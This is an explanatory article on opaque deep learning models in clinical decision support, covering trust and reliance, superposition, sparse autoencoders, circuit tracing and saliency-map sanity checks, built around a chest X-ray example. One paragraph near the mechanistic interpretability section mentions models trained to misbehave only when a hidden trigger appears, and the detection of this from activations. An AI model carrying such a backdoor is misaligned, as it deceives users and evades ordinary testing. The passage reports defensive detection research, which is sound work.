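# Opaque Deep Learning Models in Decision Support: Explanations, Uncertainty and Human-Systems Integration

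## What are opacity, decision support and human-systems integration?

A decision aid is a computer system that gives a prediction, recommendation or alert to a person, who then makes the decision. Many current aids use deep learning, in which a program finds its own settings from large numbers of examples. The resulting models are often accurate, but even their developers usually cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement in high-stakes fields such as medicine and the military, where a human expert makes the final decision with support from the AI's output. The expert therefore has to judge both the case and the AI's advice.

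Suppose a hospital has a decision aid that takes one frontal chest X-ray and shows the physician the probability that the patient has pneumonia, say 0.80. The physician has also examined the patient and must decide whether to start antibiotics, order another scan or send the patient home. *CheXNet* (2017) describes a real forerunner of this aid, a 121-layer network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Its developers trained it on a collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays, each labeled for up to 14 diseases.

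Tomsett and colleagues point out that developers train a model toward a narrow goal they can write down mathematically, and people then use its output for decisions that nobody has expressed that way. For example, a model may estimate the probability of pneumonia, but a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics.

### Printed rules and trained weights

To a computer an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ … xₙ, weights w₁ … wₙ and constant b outputs

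f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and "deep" means only that there are many layers. In a convolutional network such as CheXNet, a unit covers a small patch of the image, and the network reuses the same weights at every position. The last layer turns its total into a number between 0 and 1, which the screen shows as a probability.

A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It runs a labeled X-ray through the network and measures how far the output is from the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none). It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts it slightly in that direction. After many passes through the collection, the developers have a very long table of numbers that together perform well on the examples.

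Older advisory programs worked differently. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules acquired from experts. Under its Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

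The program also recorded, in a tree, every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how a doctor could query this record. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in the hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was working through, the three conditions it had already established, and the conclusion the answer would help settle. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one goal up the tree. Typing HOW showed how a fact had been established. If the doctor had supplied the fact, the program replied "You said so," followed by the number of the question. Scott and colleagues wrote that when the rules themselves make the reasons plain, printing them can be enough to explain the program's reasoning.

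An engineer could also trace a neural network's computation by printing every multiplication that led from the X-ray to 0.80. The printout would be complete and exact but useless to the physician, because the network's numbers are not labeled with medical terms like those in MYCIN's rules.

MYCIN's openness had limits, since a reader could see the full chain of rules and still be unsure why the rules were sensible. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) credits the rule traces with improving users' trust and insight, but adds that they rested on a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation for people. When MYCIN's developers reused the same explanations to teach students, they were surprised at how little the explanations accomplished.

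### Opacity, explainability and display transparency

A model is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced a given output. This can happen even when nothing about the model is secret: a hospital could own an X-ray model and store every weight on its own disk, yet still not know why the model produced a particular result. The National Academies committee compares the difficulty to explaining how to ride a bike. It also notes that the effect of a learning system's training inputs can be opaque. For example, nobody can readily tell which of the 112,120 images led to a particular behavior in a network such as CheXNet.

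The committee distinguishes two things a user may need from a system, display transparency and explainability. Display transparency is real-time information about what the system is doing, how well it is doing it, and what it will do next. The X-ray aid's screen might show that the image is too blurred for a reliable reading, or that the aid is still processing an earlier scan. Explainability is the ability to give "satisfactory, accurate, and efficient explanations" of results, and it concerns the factors behind an output the system has already produced. The aid might mark the areas of the image most indicative of pneumonia, as CheXNet did with a heatmap. A persuasive account that does not match what the model computed does not meet the definition, because it is not accurate.

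"Backward" refers to the model's output. The physician has usually not decided yet, so an explanation can still affect the decision if there is time to read it. When there is little time, in the committee's opinion, people rely mainly on display transparency, which supports their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Explanations then help mainly afterward, by improving the user's mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves and where it fails. An emergency physician with a patient in distress relies mainly on the display, but may have time by the end of the shift to review the odd cases using explanations.

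Researchers in the field use these terms loosely. Tomsett and colleagues call a system "interpretable" when people can understand the reasons for its output, which is close to what the committee means by "explainable". "Transparency" alone may refer to openness about data, algorithms or an organization.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust in a system from reliance on it. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects the system to serve their aims, although the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it fails. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A physician may think highly of a decision aid and still overrule it repeatedly, or dislike it and follow it because the ward is full. Similarly, an operator who trusts an automatic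 system may have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. With a decision aid, following wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Neither error is enough to establish the user's attitude. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that overreliance may reflect excessive trust, but may also come from a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

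Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on advice appropriately.

They also found that researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. Suppose the physician first reads an X-ray as clear, the aid agrees, and both are wrong. Ten of the 22 studies use a scheme that counts this as overreliance because the final answer matches bad advice. Another ten use a scheme that leaves the case out because the physician and the aid happened to make the same mistake. The second scheme seems better at showing whether advice changed anything, but it takes more work because the experimenter has to collect an answer before showing the advice,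 as 20 of the studies did.

### A hundred X-rays

Suppose the X-ray aid turns its probability into a recommendation, pneumonia or no pneumonia, and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The physician follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and wrongly rejects the other 8. Of the 20 wrong recommendations, the physician corrects 5 and accepts 15. Together they get 77 cases right, fewer than the 80 the aid would get right alone. If the physician had corrected 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, they would have gotten 84 right.

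| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice corrected (of 20) | Pair's score | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few corrections | 72 | 5 | 77 | 80 |
| More corrections | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |

Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that the user rejects and replaces with the right answer. Here it is 25% in the first row and 60% in the second. (With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one is enough. With five, the user must also find the right one.) If *a* is the aid's accuracy, *f* the share of right recommendations that the user follows and *r* the error recovery, then

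pair's accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × r.

The user and the aid together are more accurate than the aid alone only when the wrong recommendations the user corrects outnumber the right ones the user rejects. This requires *r* to exceed a(1 − f)/(1 − a), which in this example is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, or more than 8 corrections in 20. The threshold rises with the aid's accuracy. If the aid is right 90 times in 100, a physician who rejects one right recommendation in ten loses 9 cases and must catch all 10 errors to come out ahead. If it is right 95 times, even catching all 5 errors is not enough unless the physician also rejects fewer right recommendations.

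The formula reproduces experimental results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test, selected so that the AI's answer was right 60% of the time. People who saw the answer with an AI-written explanation followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and answered correctly 47.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. The formula therefore gives 72.5% correct overall, which matches the measured accuracy. For people who saw only the answer, the rates were 62.5% and 27.5%, which gives 48.5% correct, below the AI's own 60%. Each group had only 20 people, who answered ten questions each.

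In complementary performance, a person and an aid together do better than either alone. The law test experiment had no group working without AI, so it could not test whether people did better with the aid than without it. If the physician alone would read 70 of the 100 X-rays correctly, a joint score of 77 is better than the physician's score but worse than the aid's.

That mixed result is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. On average, people working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

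Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a user and a decision aid together are more accurate than either alone. They assume a yes-or-no question and a user who never abandons an answer that the aid shares. The pair then outperforms both exactly when, in disagreements, the user is right more often than wrong both in the cases where they keep their own answer and in the cases where they switch to the aid's.

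They checked this against seven clinical datasets, and only three showed complementary performance. In one that did not, radiologists classified knee MRI scans with a simulated aid. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of cases, the aid in 80% and the pair in 77%. When the aid disagreed with them, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right in only 202 of those cases. Endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions with a real aid did achieve complementary performance: 77% alone, 73% for the aid and 80% together. They kept their own answer against the aid's 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. In all four datasets without complementary performance, the aid was more accurate than the humans, which fits the arithmetic of the rising bar. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap."

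### Human-systems integration

Much of the difference between 5 corrections and 12 may come from factors outside the model, such as whether the physician has two minutes or twenty seconds for each image, whether anyone has taught the staff which patients the aid handles badly, and whether the hospital has a procedure for cases where physician and aid disagree. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing, building, testing and sustaining a technology together with the people, training and procedures it depends on.

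The term human-systems integration (HSI) is common in defense procurement. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering and Architecture* guidance describes the aim of HSI as considering the human element in all phases of acquiring a system, and the department's HSI guidebook gives best practices for seven domains of the work. The department expects benefits that include better use of manpower, lower training costs, shorter maintenance times and easier acceptance by users. A well-designed screen can help with some of these, but it cannot replace missing staff or training.

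Systems that learn give another reason for the wider view, because their users may not know how the current model behaves. The National Academies committee warns that developers can update a system remotely with little notice, leaving the operator with an outdated mental model even though the display looks the same. Tomsett and colleagues describe a similar military problem, in which an analyst has to use a coalition partner's model without having been trained to use it, and on data unlike the data its developers used. In the hospital, the supplier might replace the X-ray model overnight. A physician who had learned over several months that the aid tends to miss pneumonia behind the heart would keep checking there, but might overlook whatever the new model misses. To prevent that, the hospital needs to require the supplier to announce each change, and to assign a staff member to retest the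 aid and tell the physicians what is different.

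## Why can a deep model's reasons not be read from its weights?

A hospital that has every weight of its X-ray model may still not know why the model gave a patient a 0.80 probability of pneumonia. Access to the weights removes only secrecy, which is one of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy (reading and writing code is a specialist skill), and a mismatch between mathematical optimization in very many dimensions and the way people reason. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy.

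### What publishing the weights changes

Publishing the weights does not even remove all the secrecy around a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most models called open source are really "open-weight", because their developers release the weights but withhold the training code and data. For example, a hospital with an open-weight X-ray model could not check whether the training images included any children.

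According to *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), outsiders who want to fully understand a model's structure must also be able to query it, see its parameters and code, read how its developers trained it, and retrain it themselves. None of this requires the model's mechanism to be simple, so a developer could provide all of it for a model that people still cannot read.

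A user can overcome technical illiteracy by learning, or by hiring someone with the knowledge. An engineer on the hospital's staff could explain what kind of image the network accepts and what its output number means, but could not answer the question about the 0.80 any better than the physician could. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes between systems that are opaque in practice, because a particular user lacks the means to understand them, and systems that are opaque in principle, because nobody can understand them, including their developers. It places many learned systems in both groups, since a person may not know which parts of the finished program came from the programmers and which from the data. "In principle" may be too strong, because researchers have worked out how parts of some networks function.

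*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that organizations can also use technical opacity as an excuse to withhold information that outsiders could understand, such as the system's objective, its input data and the factors it uses. A supplier may truthfully tell the hospital that nobody can explain the 0.80, but it can still disclose who labeled the training X-rays, which scanners produced them and how often the model was wrong for each group of patients.

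### Nobody chose the features

The difficulty begins with training, because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In older kinds of machine learning, a feature was an item of input data, such as the patient's age. Researchers who study the insides of networks use the word for something the network has come to represent internally (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector, a unit in an image network that responds to curves. Later units combine curves into more complex shapes. The developers did not specify a curve detector, and other people discovered it afterward by examining the trained network.

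Unlike the terms in MYCIN's rules, a network's features are unlabeled, so an engineer has to guess what each one represents from the inputs that activate it. Some may have no good name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description", and note that researchers have mostly studied concepts that people can easily understand.

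### Neurons with several meanings

In many networks, a concept may correspond to a pattern of activity across many neurons (another word for units). A neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Labeling each neuron with one concept is therefore not a reliable way to make the printout of a network's computation easier to follow. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. An engineer cannot tell from that neuron's high output alone whether the picture contains an animal or a car.

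A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons to hold them. A layer with two neurons shows how this could work. The outputs of the two neurons are a pair of numbers, which makes them a point on a plane. Three features can share the plane if each gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

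When a feature is present, the layer adds its direction to the stored point. A later layer measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying each coordinate of the point by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the stored point is (1, 0), and measuring A, B and C gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference, since B and C are absent and should measure zero. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves the correct values, (1, 0, 0).

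| Features present | Stored point | Measured A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are. The neurons are also hard to interpret one at a time. For example, the second neuron has the value 0.87 whether B is present alone or together with A.

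The arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1 case in 100, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 cases in 10,000, and the network can represent the third feature with almost no interference. If each is instead present in half of all cases, two or more coincide half the time. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Interference between any two features is then much smaller than in the triangle.

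*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks. As in real networks, some neurons responded to one feature and others to several, often within the same layer. According to the paper, superposition itself is likely to occur in real models, but it is much less certain that their features form the same geometric arrangements, such as triangles, so there is little reason to expect these shapes in an X-ray model.

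Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes research by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose by accident during training, from noise and from regularization (extra terms that keep a network's numbers small). Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

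A neuron may seem to combine two concepts simply because it responds to a word with two meanings, such as "bank" in a sentence about money and in a sentence about a river. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared by two senses of a word encode the word's form, and only a small remainder is due to superposition. The usual measures cannot distinguish these cases, so they risk overestimating superposition. This finding does not make the neurons any easier for a physician to read, but it matters to researchers because their main tool for separating features is based on the superposition hypothesis.

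### One input's effect depends on the others

Suppose an engineer somehow had a correct label for every feature. The weights would still not show how much each one mattered to a given patient's result. Take a unit that receives two features, a white patch in the lung (*p*) and a blurred heart border (*q*), each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and outputs

ReLU(p + q − 1).

Both weights are 1. In a patient with a sharp heart border, adding the patch changes the total from −1 to 0, and the output stays at 0. In a patient with a blurred border, adding it raises the output from 0 to 1. The patch has the same weight in both patients but affects the output only in the second. When both signs are present, there is no single right way to divide credit for the output between them, which is a problem for feature attribution, the family of methods that try to do so.

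One such unit is as easy to follow as a MYCIN rule with two conditions. The difficulty comes from the number of units. Each ReLU is either on, passing its total along, or off. Which units are on determines which weights matter for a given image. Twenty units allow up to 1,048,576 combinations. Networks such as CheXNet have far more than twenty, so an explanation that holds for one X-ray may not hold for the next.

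### Equally accurate models can have different reasons

Training can also produce different sets of weights from the same data. Suppose every X-ray with pneumonia in a small training collection shows a white patch and carries a marker from the portable scanner, because the sickest patients were scanned in bed. The clear X-rays have neither. A simple model multiplies each sign by a weight and adds the results. The following three versions all fit the collection perfectly.

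| Weight on patch | Weight on marker | Score, both present | Score, neither present | Score, patch without marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column shows a new patient who walked to the X-ray room. The models disagree completely about this patient, and we can't tell which to believe from their perfect scores on the collection. Anyone can spot the model that relies on the marker when there are two labeled weights, but in a deep network the same dependence could be spread across thousands of unlabeled ones.

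Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, report that classifiers with comparable accuracy on the same data can produce substantially different rankings of input importance. Some of that difference may come from the ranking methods, which often treat inputs as independent when they are not. Still, the small example shows that the models themselves can differ even when they fit the data equally well.

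Two very different tables of weights can also describe the same model. If an engineer reorders the ten neurons of a layer and moves their connections with them, every output stays the same, and there are 3,628,800 such orderings. The hospital therefore cannot compare the two files to tell how much the supplier's new model differs from the old one. It has to run both models on the same patients.

Researchers hope that networks trained on similar tasks work in similar ways, so that findings about one apply to others. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of this idea, since similar features and patterns of computation recur across models. The evidence for a stronger form, in which internal representations converge, rests on similarity measures that recent studies found fragile. Someone who had explained one version of an X-ray model would therefore need to check the explanation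 again on the next version.

### Separating the features with sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. Its best-known tool for dealing with polysemantic neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations (the neurons' output values) of the first. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of candidate features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the few features that are not zero. Training minimizes

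(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature values),

where λ sets how strongly the training penalizes active features. The penalty is there because people can read a short list of active features more easily than a long one.

In the triangle example, an autoencoder that used the directions A, B and C would turn the point (1, 0) into the list (1, 0, 0) and rebuild the point exactly. Given A and B together, it would identify the right features but underestimate their strength, producing (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilding the point as (0.25, 0.43), which is half as far from zero as the true point.

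*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The researchers trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to sarcasm. To grade how well the labels fit, the researchers had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, score examples from 0 to 3. They also raised and lowered features, and the model's output often changed as expected from the labels. This is better evidence for a label than a match between the label and some text.

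Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features may miss up to about a third of it. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but roughly 65% were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left only about 12 million in use. The team also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

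Later work has improved the autoencoders but not resolved that doubt. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary more. This is a problem for medicine, where a decision aid's rare features may be the ones that matter in an unusual case.

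A feature can also miss inputs that its label covers. One that seems to detect words starting with S may not respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word responds instead. Anyone relying on the general feature would wrongly conclude that no such word was present. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an autoencoder's output as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, not as the model's true list of concepts.

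### Tracing how features produce an answer

A list of features shows what a network represents but not how the network uses those features. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are small groups of components that together perform a task. One of the clearest examples comes from a two-layer language model. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A component in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, a component in the second layer locates the position with that trace, and the model predicts the token there, C. Disabling the second-layer components makes the model worse at using earlier text, so the evidence for this account is experimental as well as observational. Larger models have more complicated versions of the same mechanism.

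*Circuit Tracing* automates part of this search with a replacement model. Transformers, the usual type of language model, have attention components, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. The method replaces the perceptrons with a more readable network of sparse features, then graphs how those features influence one another and the next token for a single prompt. The work used an 18-layer model. Anthropic (2025) later released tools that make such graphs for popular open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for its mechanisms, though it does not show them what those mechanisms are.

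The graph's faithfulness depends on how much the substitute borrows from the original model. For a single prompt, researchers copy the original's attention patterns and add corrections for the remaining errors, so the substitute matches the original exactly. Barez and colleagues report that when the substitute's activations completely replaced the original's, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts from a general text collection. Because researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another.

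The review estimates that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in its target behavior. The rest may run through backup routes or come into play only in unusual cases. Most current methods trace a single token, so an answer of several paragraphs, which depends on many tokens in sequence, remains hard to explain. Training the substitute network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and according to the review, the method is impractical for the largest models.

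A proposed circuit may pass careful tests and still be wrong. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues worked out how small networks had learned to perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and offered an account that covers both. These networks were tiny, their task was exactly defined, and several experts had studied them for years. Working out how a large medical model reaches a diagnosis is much harder, because nobody can write down in advance what the right mechanism would be.

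Partial knowledge of a model's internals can still be valuable. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears, which ordinary tests can miss. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behavior from the models' internal activations. But Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which automated investigators predicted a model's responses under changed conditions no better with tools for reading activations than with transcripts alone. The review calls the obstacles "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" and advises developers to combine the study of mechanisms with ordinary testing. That advice fits the evidence, because the methods have found real structure in large models but cannot yet establish the complete reason for an answer.

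### When the user has minutes

None of these methods is ready for a physician to use while a patient waits. A graph of one prompt can contain so many features and connections that a specialist has to prune and group them before anyone can understand it. Researchers developed the methods mainly on language models and have done only limited large-scale work on modern convolutional networks, the type used in CheXNet. A faster computer would reduce the computing time but would not supply the missing parts of the explanation.

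A decision aid can produce a heatmap or a written explanation within seconds, but neither shows the model's full computation. Each needs separate evidence that it matches what the model did.

It is better to analyze the X-ray aid's internals in the developer's laboratory, either before the hospital installs a new version or after an unexplained error. An engineer there has weeks to investigate whether the model relies on the scanner's marker, and can test this by removing the marker from a few hundred images and running them again. The hospital can then give its physicians information they can use at the bedside, such as a warning that the aid gives too many alarms on portable scans.

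A physician who has that warning, a portable scan and a result of 0.80 can see a reason for caution without examining the weights. If the patient has no fever and the lungs sound clear, the physician can, in a few minutes, compare the image with an earlier one or order a second X-ray on the fixed scanner.

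## What do explanation methods show, and how can they mislead?

The heatmap or written reason that a physician sees beside an aid's output is usually a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method or the model itself produced it after the output. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the output. Nobody can judge this from appearance alone, because an unfaithful explanation may be just as plausible. The common methods also explain different things about an output, so two faithful explanations of the same output can differ.

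Suppose a version of the X-ray aid also takes the patient's temperature. To keep the arithmetic short, this example reduces the input to two findings, fever and a shadow on the lung, each present or absent. The aid's output is 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with fever alone, 0.50 with the shadow alone and 0.90 with both, as in this patient.

### How the methods work

Occlusion hides part of the input and runs the model again to see how much the output changes. Hiding the fever lowers this patient's output from 0.90 to 0.50, a drop of 0.40, and hiding the shadow instead lowers it to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. For an image, the program hides one small patch at a time. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided chest X-rays into a grid of 256 squares, filled each square in turn with gray, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. Occlusion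 can miss evidence that appears twice, because hiding one copy changes nothing if the other is enough. The gray square is also unlike anything in the training images, so it may itself cause part of the change.

A gradient heatmap shows how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It applies to pixels the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. If the output has leveled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for an important patch. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a reference image, often all black, and moving in small steps to the real one. Each pixel's share of the change in output is its total change in brightness multiplied by its average gradient along the way.

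Grad-CAM, another common heatmap, uses the network's last grid of features instead of the pixels. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a 121-layer network of the same type as CheXNet. In their network, this grid has 10 × 10 positions, each with 1,024 features. Grad-CAM weights each feature by its average effect on the score, adds up the weighted features at each position and keeps only the positive totals. It then stretches those 100 values over the whole X-ray, which makes the colored areas look soft.

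LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one patient with a weighted sum. It runs the model on many altered copies of the case, gives more influence to copies closer to the original, and finds the weights that fit best. If all four combinations of findings have equal influence, the best weights are 0.30 for fever and 0.50 for the shadow. If each missing finding halves a copy's influence, the weights become 0.33 and 0.53. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a different sample of copies can produce a different explanation for the same patient.

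SHAP uses Shapley values, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats each finding as a player, whose share is the average change in the model's output when that finding is added, taken over every possible order of adding the findings.

| Order | Fever adds | Shadow adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Shadow first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
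| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For *d* findings, the share of finding *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, |S| is the number of findings in S, and v(S) is the output when only those findings are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the findings in S come before *i* in a random order. With 20 findings there are over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

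The two shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90, but they hide the interaction between the fever and the shadow. Fever alone adds 0.20 and the shadow alone adds 0.40, which together would bring the output to 0.70. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A second model with outputs of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 has no interaction but produces the same shares, 0.30 and 0.50. The two models give different outputs for a patient who has only a fever (0.30 and 0.40), and the physician cannot tell from the shares which model the hospital bought.

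The shares also depend on the reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows with a similar two-feature model that changing the reference case changes the attribution, even though the model and its prediction stay the same. If the reference case here is a patient who already has a fever, fever gets 0 and the shadow gets 0.60. Neither division is wrong, but a physician who sees only the shares has to guess which reference case was used.

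A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. If the aid reports pneumonia when its output is above 0.60, removing either the fever or the shadow from the input alone would change the answer. Counterfactuals describe the model rather than the disease, so a drug that reduces the fever would lower the aid's output without treating the pneumonia.

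Finally, a language model can write reasons for its own answer. It generates them one token at a time, like any other text, without inspecting its weights. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model uses earlier tokens as input for later ones.

| Method | Question it answers | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How far does the output fall without this part? | Fever 0.40, shadow 0.60 |
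| Gradient heatmap | How does the output respond to a tiny change in each pixel? | A map of the X-ray |
| LIME | Which weighted sum best imitates the model on similar cases? | 0.30 and 0.50, or 0.33 and 0.53 |
| SHAP | How can we divide the difference from a reference case? | 0.30 and 0.50, or 0 and 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to another answer? | No fever, or no shadow |
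| Written reasons | How does the model justify its answer in words? | For example, "fever and a shadow" |

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can explain a trained network only if it depends on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible, although the signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map.

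In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks memorized more than 95% of them. These networks had learned no real connection between image and label, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomization test depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on composite images in which only one of the objects determined the label, and it highlighted the right object. Failing the original test is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps are always wrong.

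Other tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that retrains the model after removing these pixels. Several methods did about as well on this benchmark as random rankings. Later work found that filling in the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such results, as the gray squares can in occlusion.

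### Plausible heatmaps on wrong answers

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test again in the 2026 chest X-ray study. After Chapagai and colleagues randomized their network's output layer, the new maps barely correlated with the old ones (0.03). They then tested whether a score based on such maps could detect errors. They trained the network on X-rays from one US hospital and evaluated it there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions in all. When the network reported a finding, it was wrong 64% of the time at the training hospital, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi.

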